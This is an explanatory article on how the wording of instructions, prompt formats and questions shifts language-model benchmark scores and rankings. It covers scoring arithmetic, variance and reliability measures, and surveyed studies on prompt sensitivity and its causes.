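# How Instruction Wording Changes LLM Benchmark Scores, and What Score Variance Across Instructions Measures

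## How a benchmark turns an instruction into a score

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. A benchmark is a standard test for language models, with a fixed set of questions, reference answers and a rule for marking. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers, companies and governments use the scores to compare models and decide what a model is fit for. The score is usually the percentage of questions the model got right.

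A benchmark gives the model each question with an instruction, a line or two that explains the task ("choose the correct option", "name the rhetorical device in this sentence"). There are always many ways to word the instruction, and a person would read most of them as the same request. But a model's answers can change with the wording, and its score can change enough to alter which of two models scores higher, as Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues found in *State of What Art?* (2024).

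A benchmark usually holds many tasks. A task is one kind of problem, such as detecting a rhetorical device, with its own items and marking rule. An item is one question or input with its reference answer. The grader is the rule, program or other model that turns an answer into a mark. The evaluation protocol is the full set of the evaluator's choices, including the selection of items, the layout of the text and the marking. That term comes from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

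### One item, from prompt to mark

MMLU is easy to follow because its items are simple. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected its 15,908 multiple-choice questions in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, and each subject is a task. One anatomy question asks which term describes the body's ability to maintain its normal state. The options are (A) anabolism, (B) catabolism, (C) tolerance and (D) homeostasis, and the correct answer is D.

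*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) shows the prompt, meaning the whole text that a model receives, for this item in HELM, the paper's suite of benchmarks, which includes MMLU. The prompt opens with "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about anatomy." It then gives a solved question about the pleura, the membrane around the lungs, with four options and the line "Answer: C". (HELM normally includes five solved questions, but the printed example has one.) The prompt ends with the item itself, its lettered options, and the word "Answer:" with nothing after it.

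The opening sentence of the MMLU prompt is an odd instruction because it doesn't tell the model to do anything. It suits an older kind of model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how people first used language models as a clever autocomplete, getting answers by showing them a few examples followed by an unfinished phrase. The MMLU prompt is likewise written so that the natural continuation is a letter.

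The program that runs the benchmark builds the prompt by filling in an instruction template, which Mizrahi and colleagues define as a string with placeholders for the items. MMLU's instruction is one sentence with a blank for the subject's name, so the same sentence is used for all 57 tasks.

The model then computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come after "Answer:". HELM has the model output the single most probable token. Hendrycks and colleagues instead compared only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the most probable letter as the model's answer. Comparing the model's written text with the reference is called exact match, and reading the answer from the probabilities is called log-likelihood scoring. According to the same textbook, log-likelihood scoring is more common for models that have only had their first training on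 raw text, and exact match is standard for models that have been further trained as assistants. With either method, the item scores 1 if the answer is D and 0 otherwise.

Marking is harder when the answer is free text, because people can express one idea in many different sentences, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) call this the Key Problem. Benchmark makers get round it by restricting the possible answers, as MMLU does, by using another model as the grader, or by paying people to read the answers. Instructions raise a similar problem, because an evaluator can word the same instruction in many ways and the model has to cope with them.

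### What counts as rewording the instruction

The anatomy prompt has four kinds of text in it, and an evaluator can change any of them while leaving the rest alone.

| Part of the prompt | In the anatomy example | A possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The sentence announcing multiple-choice questions about anatomy | "Below are some anatomy questions, each with several options and an answer" |
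| Item | The homeostasis question and its four options | Another anatomy question |
| Format | The labels "Question:" and "Answer:", the line breaks, the letters with full stops | "Q:" for "Question:", or "(A)" for "A." |
| Worked examples | The solved question about the pleura | A different solved question, or none |

A change counts as rewording the instruction only if it is in the first row and leaves the task the same, with the same items and the same correct answers. An instruction set is a group of instructions for one task that all meet this condition. The edits can be tiny. Mizrahi and colleagues examined one that replaces "excludes" with "lacks". An instruction that adds a demand, such as a limit on the length of the answer, does not qualify because it changes the task.

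*PAFT* (2025), a paper on training models to tolerate different prompts, includes a realistic set of instruction templates for HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. In one template the model has to say which option "correctly predicts the outcome", in another which option "best forecasts the correct ending", and in a third it has to "identify the most accurate prediction of the final result". In all of them the model is told to answer with a letter. Most readers would accept these instructions as equivalent, although a strict reader might object that the ending of a passage is not quite the same as the final result of the events in it. The templates also show how easily format can change along with wording, since one has a space between its two sentences and several others have none.

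Some changes affect only the prompt's format. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026), a paper on comparing compressed models, tests MMLU items in three layouts: one with "Question:" and "Answer:", a compact one with "Q:" and "Options:", and one that puts the options inline and ends with "The answer is". The paper calls this prompt sensitivity, a label other authors use for rewordings, so readers have to check which part of the prompt changed. Liang and colleagues describe two ways of presenting a multiple-choice item that differ in more than punctuation. In the joint method, the model sees all the options and names a letter. In the separate method, the evaluator attaches each option to the question in turn and compares the probabilities, so the model never sees the options together. Switching between the two methods changes what the model has to do, even when the instruction's wording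 stays the same.

### From marks to scores

Write *s(t, i, d)* for the mark that a model earns on item *d* of task *t* under instruction *i*. If the task has *n* items, the model's score on the task under that instruction is the mean of the marks:

$$S(t,i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n} s(t,i,d)$$

Suppose a task has ten items and an instruction set of three, and a model gets six items right under the first instruction, seven under the second and eight under the third. Then *S(t,*1*)* is 60%, *S(t,*2*)* is 70% and *S(t,*3*)* is 80%. The task-level score for the instruction set is the mean of these, 70%. With *k* instructions the formula is

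$$\bar{S}(t) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} S(t,i)$$

and the model's overall score is the mean of the task-level scores over all *T* tasks:

$$\bar{S} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \bar{S}(t)$$

*CIF-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) averages in this way over five instructions per task. It averages each item's scores over the instructions first, then averages over the items. This gives the same number as the reverse order as long as the model is tested on every item under every instruction.

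Benchmarks differ in how they average results into a final score. A mean over tasks gives every task the same weight, while a mean over items gives more weight to tasks with more items. A model that scores 90% on a task of 100 items and 50% on a task of 900 has a mean over tasks of 70% and a mean over items of 54%. MMLU's official script averages over items. Biderman and colleagues report that averaging over the 57 subjects instead shifts MMLU results by several percentage points, and that publications often leave out which average they used. Two people can therefore publish different scores from identical marks, without any change in instruction wording.

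### Variance, reliability and validity

Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is, which their average doesn't show. It is the mean of the numbers' squared distances from their average. For 60, 70 and 80, the average is 70, the squared distances are 100, 0 and 100, and the variance is 200 divided by 3, or about 66.7.

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it has the same units as the original numbers. For scores of 60%, 70% and 80%, it is about 8.2 percentage points.

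The meaning of a variance depends on which scores it is calculated from. The three scores above come from one model on one task under three instructions, so their variance is a phrasing variance. The variance of one model's scores across the tasks in a benchmark is the between-task variance, which mostly reflects that some subjects are harder for the model than others. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on MMLU in 2020, the largest version scored 43.9% overall, with 69% in US foreign policy and 26% in college chemistry. They used only one template, so none of this spread comes from varying the instruction.

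Variance across instructions bears on reliability, which is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated under equivalent conditions. Validity is the degree to which it measures what people take it to measure. A bathroom scale that reads three kilograms too high every morning is reliable, but its reading is not a valid measure of weight. If the error were corrected, the scale would measure weight well but would still be a poor measure of fitness.

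Benchmark questions, such as those about anatomy, are meant to measure a broader ability. How well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure is called its construct validity, a term from psychology for which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from conferences on machine learning and language processing, notes that if a test of "intelligence" has low construct validity, a high score on it may be irrelevant or misleading. Rewording an instruction repeats the measurement under equivalent conditions, so it first tests reliability, which is the consistency of the scores.

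### Why benchmarks settled on one instruction

Until recently, hardly anyone ran that test routinely. Mizrahi and colleagues note that MMLU, HELM and BIG-bench (a very large collection of tasks from many contributors) each used one instruction template per task. LMENTRY, a benchmark of elementary tasks such as writing a word that does not contain a given letter, was an exception. It had three templates for each task and reported a model's average score across them.

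Using a single template mainly made it easier to compare models. Liang and colleagues found that before HELM, the average model had results on only 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios (roughly, its tasks). Even when two models had scores on the same test, the conditions often differed. On HellaSwag, for example, some developers had given their model extra training for the test, while others had only prompted it. HELM ran 30 models with the same prompts and raised the coverage to 96%. Publishing a template also lets developers of later models run the same test and compare the results with earlier ones. However, Mizrahi and colleagues name GPT-4 and Gemini among the prominent models whose developers did not disclose the templates behind their scores.

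Expense was another reason to use only one instruction. HELM's 4,939 runs used about 12 billion tokens, with $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 hours of processor time for open ones. Using five instructions instead of one would have multiplied most of that by five. Liang and colleagues did repeat their runs three times, but they varied the worked examples and kept the instruction the same.

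They also argued on principle for plain, shared wording. They saw prompting as something users do, and thought a good model should respond to ordinary language without "model-specific incantations". This is a sound reason not to tune the wording for each model, but a weaker reason to use only one wording, since users write differently and a single template represents only one user's phrasing.

A shared template can also favor some models over others. Liang and colleagues concede that some models may be better suited to other prompts. Their example is T0++, which its developers designed to work without worked examples but HELM tested with five. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science now recommends marking every model's answers the same way, but its guide makes the strictness of the prompt depend on the purpose of the evaluation. An evaluator who wants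 to measure the most a model can do may adapt the prompt to that model.

Tools for running a benchmark with several instructions have existed for years. Biderman and colleagues maintain lm-eval, a widely used program for running benchmarks, which can run many prompts for one task and analyse the variance across them. It also includes a default prompt for every task, so that users can compare results directly with earlier work. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) still uses a fixed prompt, putting each multiple-choice item into the same template. A benchmark run this way yields one *S(t, i)* per task, which is not enough to estimate variance across instructions. The published score may be close to the mean over equivalent wordings or far from it, and readers cannot tell which.

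## How far scores and rankings move when the wording changes

Researchers measure how far a published score can differ from the scores under other wordings by running the same models on the same items with many different prompts. Some studies change only the prompt's format, some reword the instruction, and some reword the questions. A new format or instruction applies the same change to every item in the task, whereas rewording the questions changes each item differently. The two kinds of experiment have produced rather different results on whether the models keep the same ranking.

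### Changing only the format

Some of the most extreme results concern prompt format. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, tested LLaMA-2 in three sizes, two versions of Falcon-7B, and GPT-3.5 on 53 multiple-choice and classification tasks. They wrote a small grammar that produces equivalent formats. For a prompt with the labels "Passage:" and "Answer:", it can change the punctuation after each label, the capitalization, the spacing between the parts, and the numbering of the options. They kept the instruction's wording and the worked examples the same.

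For each task they drew ten formats at random and calculated the spread, which is the highest accuracy minus the lowest. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting, and the largest gap between equivalent formats was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. For GPT-3.5 they searched 320 formats, using half of their budget to find the best format and half to find the worst. The median spread was 6.4 points and the largest was 56.

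The 76-point gap is the most extreme case among dozens of tasks and several models, and the typical gap is about a tenth as large. The spread also depends on how many formats the evaluator tries, because adding a format can widen it but not narrow it. The spread across ten formats is therefore a lower bound on the spread across all possible formats, and spreads from studies that tried different numbers of formats are not directly comparable.

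A shift of a few points can still change which of two close models ranks higher. Sclar and colleagues looked at cases where either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one format. Under a different format, the trailing model led by at least two points 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant, meaning too large to attribute to chance in the choice of items.

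Newer models have the same weakness. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 12 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families on 3,679 multiple-choice items from four benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag. Each model answered every item under 26 configurations, which varied the format, the order of the options and the method of reading the model's answer. When the options were labelled with plain letters, gemma4-31b came first under all six option orders, but when the labels were digits, qwen3-14b did. Four of the 12 models came first in at least one configuration, although two of them did so only once each, by margins of one item and three items.

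In this experiment, the method of reading the answer affected results more than format did. With everything else fixed, the average model got 40% of the items right under all four formats, but only 31% right under all three ways of reading the answer (one from generated text and two from probabilities). Over the whole grid, gemma4-31b scored from 31% to 89%, a range that format alone does not explain.

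### Rewording the instruction

Mizrahi and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on the instruction itself. They used 39 tasks: ten from LMENTRY, 15 from BIG-bench Hard (BIG-bench tasks on which models had scored below the average person), and 14 from BIG-bench Lite, another subset of BIG-bench. The main test covered 16 open models that had been further trained to follow instructions, from families such as Flan-T5, T0, Alpaca, Vicuna and Falcon. The largest had 15 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. A smaller test covered four OpenAI models, up to GPT-3.5-Turbo.

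GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the new instructions for LMENTRY and BIG-bench Hard. An annotator then removed those that did not fit the task, about one in ten for LMENTRY and one in six for BIG-bench Hard. This left roughly 240 instructions per LMENTRY task and 175 per BIG-bench Hard task, and each model answered 100 items under each instruction. The whole evaluation had about 6.5 million instances, each consisting of one model answering one item under one instruction. The BIG-bench Lite evaluation used 7 to 12 instructions per task that other researchers had written by hand after the models were trained, so the models could not have seen them.

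Very small edits sometimes had large effects. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in LMENTRY instructions lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average and raised that of Flan-T5-XL, a bigger model from the same family, by 46 points. In one pair of instructions asking for a word without a given letter, Flan-T5-large fell from 54% to 12% and Flan-T5-XL rose from 19% to 81%. For the other 14 models, though, the same edit changed average accuracy by at most 15 points, and for 11 of them by 7 points or less.

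The OpenAI models had their own weak spots. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 81% when the instruction asked it to create a "word" that excludes a letter and 42% when it asked for a "term". A reader could object that a term is not quite a word, but it is hard to find a difference in meaning behind another result. In a rhyming task, text-davinci-002 went from 8% to 85% when a colon replaced a comma before the two candidate words. (This last edit changes punctuation, so it belongs with the formatting results.)

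The OpenAI models also scored higher under the benchmark's original instructions than their estimated average over the paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. Davinci, the oldest model, scored 21 points higher on average. A single published score can be too high or too low, as results for the open models show. With the original instructions, Alpaca-13B scored more than one standard deviation above its own average on seven of the ten LMENTRY tasks, while Flan-T5-XXL scored almost four standard deviations below its average on one task.

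### Measuring agreement about the order of models

If a new instruction changed every model's score by the same amount, the models' ranking would stay the same. To test whether it does, Mizrahi and colleagues ranked the models under each instruction and used Kendall's W to measure how closely the rankings agreed.

The calculation starts by adding up the ranks that each model receives. If all the instructions agree, the best model collects every first place and has a very low total, the worst model has a very high one, and the totals lie far apart. If the instructions disagree, good and bad ranks cancel out and the totals bunch together. W expresses the distance between the totals on a scale from 0 to 1:

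$$W = \frac{12\,D}{m^2\,n\,(n^2-1)}$$

*m* is the number of instructions, *n* is the number of models, and *D* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. The denominator scales the result so that full agreement gives 1.

Suppose models A, B and C are tested with three instructions. The first produces the order A, B, C, the second A, C, B, and the third B, A, C. Model A's ranks are 1, 1 and 2, for a total of 4, while B's total is 6 and C's is 8. The average total is 6, so the squared distances from it are 4, 0 and 4, which sum to 8. Kendall's W is then (12 × 8) / (9 × 24), or about 0.44. If all three instructions had produced the order A, B, C, the totals would have been 3, 6 and 9, and W would have been 1. With hundreds of instructions, W is almost the same as the average rank correlation between the orders from two instructions.

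Over the 39 tasks, W ranged from 0.271, for the LMENTRY task of writing a word without a given letter, to 0.913, for a logical deduction task in BIG-bench Lite. All ten LMENTRY tasks were at 0.54 or below, while all 15 BIG-bench Hard tasks were above 0.62. The BIG-bench Hard values may be higher because every instruction for those tasks included an example of the answer format, which makes a model less likely to produce the wrong kind of output.

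On one BIG-bench Hard task, the model T0pp ranked first out of 11 models under one paraphrase and ninth under another. Mizrahi and colleagues picked this pair because its rankings disagreed more than those of any other pair for that task, so it shows the worst case for that task rather than what an evaluator should expect from two random instructions. A weakness of W is that it uses only ranks, so a half-point difference between two models counts as much as a 30-point difference. A task on which the models are nearly tied can therefore have a low W even if no score moves far.

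### Recent models and instructions

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, found large effects in much stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In their main task, models had to answer a short question in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Each model answered all 100 items three times under each instruction, and a program counted the words. The table gives results for 11 of the 13 models, leaving out two Gemini models whose scores were at the floor.

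| Instruction | Answers with the right number of words |
|---|---|
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words." | 50.1% |
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.5% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words." | 46.9% |
| "Never use more or fewer than N words." | 40.8% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words." | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 28.9% |

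Few benchmark makers would write some of these sentences, and the double negative at the top did no harm. Nine of the models also took a further test in which all but one of the instructions were affirmative. "Answer using exactly N words" scored 54.9%, while "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" scored 36.7%. This result is more worrying because the second sentence is ordinary English that an evaluator could easily have chosen.

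The instructions also meant the same thing to people. All five annotators agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" requires exactly N words, yet the models scored 12.2 points lower with it than with the plain version. The lowest-scoring instruction, "Use no word count except N", reduced the score from 49.2% to 18.7%. With that wording, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth, Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved into first, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third.

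Zhan and colleagues also found that no style of wording lowers scores on every task. Instructions with "avoid" lowered scores when the model had to use a keyword exactly once (from 77.4% to 44.3%) and when its answer had to be 8 to 12 words long (from 89.4% to 80.6%). But when the model had to produce a block of JSON, a standard data format, the "avoid" version had the highest score, 20.6% against 13.1%. All of these tasks test whether the model follows the instruction itself. Scores on a knowledge test such as MMLU may not change as much, since there the instruction only introduces the question.

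Wording also matters for embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can find or group similar texts. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tested six small open models on 11 datasets with about 40 instructions for each. By choosing the instructions, they could put any of the six first in a combined ranking over all the datasets, even bge-small, which was last on the ordinary leaderboard.

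That result requires giving the favored model its best instruction for every dataset and all the other models their worst. A developer who submits a model to a leaderboard controls only that model's instruction. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen report that bge-large rose from fifth place to third in this milder case, where the other models kept their default instructions. Even this may overstate the effect, because bge-large's average rank improved only from 4.05 to 3.90 when they repeatedly redrew the datasets and instructions at random.

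The study's instructions are not all paraphrases of one another. On a dataset of Amazon reviews, where the task is to spot statements about things that did not happen, the model KaLM scored 0.958 with an instruction that named the task and 0.808 with "Assign a category to this text:", which omits what the categories are about. The default instruction for the three BGE models was to represent a sentence "for searching relevant passages", even when the task was to classify the sentiment of tweets. Some of the variation in this study therefore comes from giving a model more or less information, or the wrong task.

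*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared three prompts, from generic to specific, on 15 models, so the same caution applies to it. The caution applies even more to *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), which changed the whole prompting method for six models on HELM. The best method raised average accuracy by 6% and changed the rankings on five of seven benchmarks, though the reasoning model o3 Mini was fairly insensitive to the change in method. These results are useful to evaluators, but they do not measure phrasing variance, which requires instructions with the same meaning.

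### Rewording the questions

Other experiments keep the instruction fixed and reword the test items. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested whether vocabulary or grammar matters more. They had a language model write two new versions of each item, one that replaced words with synonyms and one that kept the words but changed the sentence structure, for example from active to passive. They ran 23 models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several sizes of Llama and Qwen3, on MMLU, SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage) and AMEGA (free-text answers about medical cases).

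Synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU by 7.72 points on average, compared with 1.64 points for changes in grammar. The difference was smaller on the other two benchmarks. On SQuAD, synonyms lowered the measure of overlap with the reference answer by 3.38 points and grammar changes lowered it by 2.72. On AMEGA, which is scored out of 50, the drops were 1.25 points for synonyms and 0.54 for grammar.

The MMLU figure for synonyms probably includes some real changes in difficulty. Kostić and colleagues print an item about the psychologist Abraham Maslow whose correct answer is "Hierarchy of needs", the usual name of his theory. The synonym version changes this answer to "Ladder of necessities" and a wrong option, "Homeostatic regulation", to "Equilibrium regulation". Psychology students would also find this version harder, because it drops the terms they learned. The grammatical changes keep all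 the words, so they are a better test of equivalent wording, and their effect was small.

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, used freer paraphrases but left the answer options unchanged. They used GPT-4o mini to write five new versions of about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, and 34 models answered them. The models ranged from bloom-560m, which scored no better than guessing, to Mistral-Large and Qwen2.5-72B.

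Across the six versions, models gave more than one answer to an average of 15–30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Accuracy usually fell as well. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher with the original questions than with a typical random mixture of versions, and one scored lower. Lunardi and colleagues suspect that the original questions were in some models' training data. They also report that rewording the instruction did not change the answers in an informal test.

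*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest score differences in this literature. The researchers rewrote 500 problems each from the benchmarks GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MMLU, and MATH-Hard (harder mathematics). Each problem had about 20 new versions on average, which could differ from the original in style, names, tone or structure. Eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters answered them all. The study gives three figures for each model. The reported accuracy is the score on the original wording, the best counts a problem as correct if the model solved any version of it, and the worst counts a problem only if the model solved every version.

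| Model on GSM8K | Worst | Reported | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38.0% | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| Phi-4 | 38.2% | 93.4% | 99.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.8% | 82.6% | 97.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.8% | 48.4% | 91.2% |

The gap between worst and best averaged 74.7 points over all the models and benchmarks. The worst score counts a problem as solved only if the model solves every version of it, so the gap is not the range of scores that a benchmark could have given with other wordings. No single wording gave Phi-4 a score of 38.2%, for example. A model with a 95% chance of solving each version of a problem, independently of the other versions, would score about 95% on any set of wordings, but its chance of solving all 21 versions would be 0.95 to the power of 21, or about 34%.

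The gap also grows with the number of versions. Thakur and colleagues found that answers to 67.2% of problems changed between right and wrong at least once across the full set of versions, and that a single new version would have revealed only 30% of these problems. They conclude that rewording can lower the scores of strong models more than those of weak ones. This is true, but partly because a model that solves 93% of the problems can gain at most 7 points.

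Their results do show that some rewrites are much more harmful than others, and that the most harmful ones are largely the same across models. Adding white space made 11.7% of correct answers wrong. Splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions did so for 48.9%, but this rewrite may not always have preserved the problem's meaning. In their example, Phi-4 had to add up the thicknesses of four books and replied that it did not have enough information. The paper prints only an abridged version of the problem, which contains none of the thicknesses. If the full version also lacked them, Phi-4's reply was correct. Only language models checked the rewritten problems and the answers, and Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that they have not compared these checks with human judgement.

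### When the order of the models holds

Almost all of these studies find that scores move, and that the amount varies by model and task. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that meaning-preserving changes lowered results on widely used benchmarks by up to about 21%. The findings on rankings differ more. Most of the studies report Kendall's τ (tau), which compares two rankings of the same models. Without ties, it is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. Identical rankings give 1, and a τ of 0.42 means that 29% of the pairs have swapped.

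| Study | What changed | Models | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kostić and colleagues, MMLU | Questions | 23 | 0.98 (synonyms), 0.99 (grammar) |
| Kostić and colleagues, SQuAD and AMEGA | Questions | 23 | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| Lunardi and colleagues | Questions | 34 | Above 0.9 on all six benchmarks |
| Zhan and colleagues | Instruction | 11 | 0.51 to 0.84 |
| *MÖVE* | Instruction, including how specific it was | 15 | 0.62 on average |
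| Parupudi | Format, option order and way of reading the answer | 12 | 0.42 on average |

Rankings changed least when researchers reworded the questions, likely in part because the effects on individual questions partly cancel out. A paraphrase may hurt a model on one item and help it on the next, so over thousands of items the main effect is a general fall in accuracy. The effect of an unfavorable instruction or format does not average out this way, because it applies to every item.

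Scores also fell by similar amounts for most models. In the synonym test on MMLU, the 20 models that started above 50% all lost between 5.7 and 10.2 points. Their original scores ranged from 57% to 86%, so these losses left their order almost unchanged. The 34 models tested by Lunardi and colleagues were even further apart, with average accuracies from 24% to 87%. Only a very large effect would reorder models spread that widely, so τ can be high even if two models a point apart switch places.

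Results from benchmarks where models score closer together support this explanation. In *MÖVE*, some models in the middle of the table moved by up to ten places between prompts on one measure, because a score change of 0.01 or 0.02 was enough to shift a model several places there. The groups at the top and bottom stayed where they were. *MemToC* (2026), which tests what models do when a tool contradicts what they remember, worded each question three ways. The rate at which a model kept its original answer varied by 7 to 15 points with the wording, which was at least as large as most differences between models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the highest rate under the reference wording and the lowest under one of the paraphrases.

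Some of this movement may come from the grading rather than the models. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of it to marking rules that reject correct answers, and finds that scores and rankings are steadier when a language model does the grading. This explanation applies less to the word-count results, because a program only had to count the words.

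## Why a model answers differently to an equivalent instruction

When a program scores answers only by counting words, a change in score must come from a change in the model's answers. A model works from the exact text of the prompt and has no built-in step that converts equivalent instructions into one shared meaning. New wording therefore changes the model's computation on every item, but it changes the answer on only some.

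### How a small shift changes an answer

The model's software splits the prompt into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers. The model updates these lists, which together form its internal state, in a series of layers. In each layer, a token's list also takes in information from the tokens before it. The model then calculates the probabilities for the next token from the last token's list. If an evaluator replaces "excludes" with "lacks", the initial list for that word changes, which changes the lists for all later tokens and therefore the probabilities.

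Suppose an item has two possible answers, and the model gives A a probability of 0.51 and B a probability of 0.49. A model that outputs the most probable token answers A. The log-odds of A, which is the natural logarithm of A's probability divided by B's, is 0.04. Suppose a new wording lowers the log-odds by 0.10:

$$\ln\frac{0.51}{0.49} = 0.04 \qquad 0.04 - 0.10 = -0.06 \qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{0.06}} = 0.485$$

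A now has probability 0.485 and B has 0.515, so the model answers B. If A is correct, the item's score drops from 1 to 0, even though A's probability fell by 2.5 percentage points. On an item where A starts at 0.95, the same shift in log-odds lowers it to 0.945 and the answer stays the same.

If the shifts favor A on some items and B on others, the gains and losses partly cancel. But a new wording or format can push the model towards the same option on every item, so that the nearly tied items all end up on that option. One way to test for such a push is to remove it with batch calibration, which measures how strongly the model favors each answer on average over a batch of items and subtracts that average before picking an answer.

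Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, tested batch calibration on eight open models and 52 multiple-choice and classification tasks. For each task, they used ten prompts that differed only in format. Calibration significantly narrowed the spread between the best and worst format in six of the eight models and raised average accuracy in all eight. Part of the format effect is therefore a general bias towards particular answers. However, the method assumes that correct answers are spread fairly evenly over the options, and its performance fell most when one answer was correct for 90% of the items.

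Near-ties can affect answers more in free text, because the model chooses each token based on those it has already written, so one changed token can change everything after it. In all eight models, accuracy varied more with format when the model wrote its answer than when the evaluator took the most probable of the listed options. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across formats was about 16 percentage points with written answers and 1.5 with listed options. Some of this difference may come from the program marking correct answers wrong because of their form.

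### Familiar wording

Near-ties explain why a small shift matters, but not why one wording helps and another hurts. An early explanation was that models do better with wording that resembles their training text. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues tested this on the models OPT and Bloom in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (2022). They used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as unsure about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. A text similar to many in the training data should have a low perplexity.

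Gonen and colleagues wrote a few prompts by hand for each task and used software to paraphrase them, producing around 100 or more prompts per task. In sorting news articles by topic, the largest OPT model scored 40.9% with "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" Across all 108 news prompts, perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.77, so prompts that were easier to predict usually worked better. On film reviews, though, the same model tended to do slightly better with less predictable prompts. When the researchers picked the three prompts with the lowest perplexity for each task, Bloom's accuracy was 2.3 points higher on average than with the handwritten prompts, but 12.5 points lower on the news task.

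This evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not vary the models' training data. Familiarity is also hard to separate from clarity. For example, the best news prompt asks for a label, as the task requires, while the worst could be read as a request for a summary.

Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, tested this more directly. They used models trained on published collections of instructions, so they knew which instructions were in the training data. They then asked 36 graduate students in language processing to write new ones for MMLU and for tasks from BIG-bench Lite. With the new instructions, the average accuracy of five models fell by 2.2 to 5.6 points, though on MMLU four of the five changed by less than one point. The new MMLU instructions also produced internal states closer to those of the familiar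 instructions than the new BIG-bench Lite instructions did, which fits the explanation that unfamiliar wording lowers accuracy. Across individual instructions, however, the link between this distance and lost accuracy was weak.

In the same study, the largest Flan-T5 model did better on seven BIG-bench datasets with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a new instruction for the right one. This result is harder to explain by clarity. The wrong instructions asked for the same kind of answer, such as a choice between categories, and the item itself often shows what the task is. The model may have used the instruction mainly to determine what kind of answer to give.

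Sun and colleagues also tried to remove the disadvantage of new wording by training a short series of vectors, placed before the prompt, to make the model's output under a paraphrase match its output under the original instruction. On the BIG-bench tasks, the gap between familiar and new instructions shrank from 4.7 points to 1.3 in Alpaca-7B and from 4.2 to 2.2 in Flan-T5-3B. This is causal evidence that training on more wordings reduces the problem, though only from two fairly small models.

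### Ambiguous instructions and particular words

Two instructions can seem equivalent to their writer and still allow different readings. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, looked for signs of this in 12,000 instructions for tasks such as writing code and solving mathematical problems. One model rewrote each instruction ten times, a second answered all the versions, and a third graded the answers from 1 to 100. The instructions with consistently high grades contained more technical terms and more explicit directions, such as "step-by-step explanation". For example, "Check the inputs" could mean checking the data's type or whether its values make sense, whereas "Validate function parameters" leaves less room for interpretation.

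Xie and colleagues then built a program that adds such terms and directions to a prompt, which reduced variation in grades on code generation by 40.7%. This is an intervention, so it is stronger evidence than the word counts, but the added text also gives the model information that the original lacked. Many of the rewrites were also not equivalent, since some added typing errors, vague qualifiers or unrelated background. The paper also reports a "scaling law" in which instructions with higher average grades have less variation. Some of that relationship is arithmetic, because a single failed version both lowers an instruction's average and raises its standard deviation.

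Ambiguity cannot fully explain why scores change. In the word-count experiments by Zhan and colleagues, scores fell even with a rewording that all the annotators read as equivalent to the original instruction.

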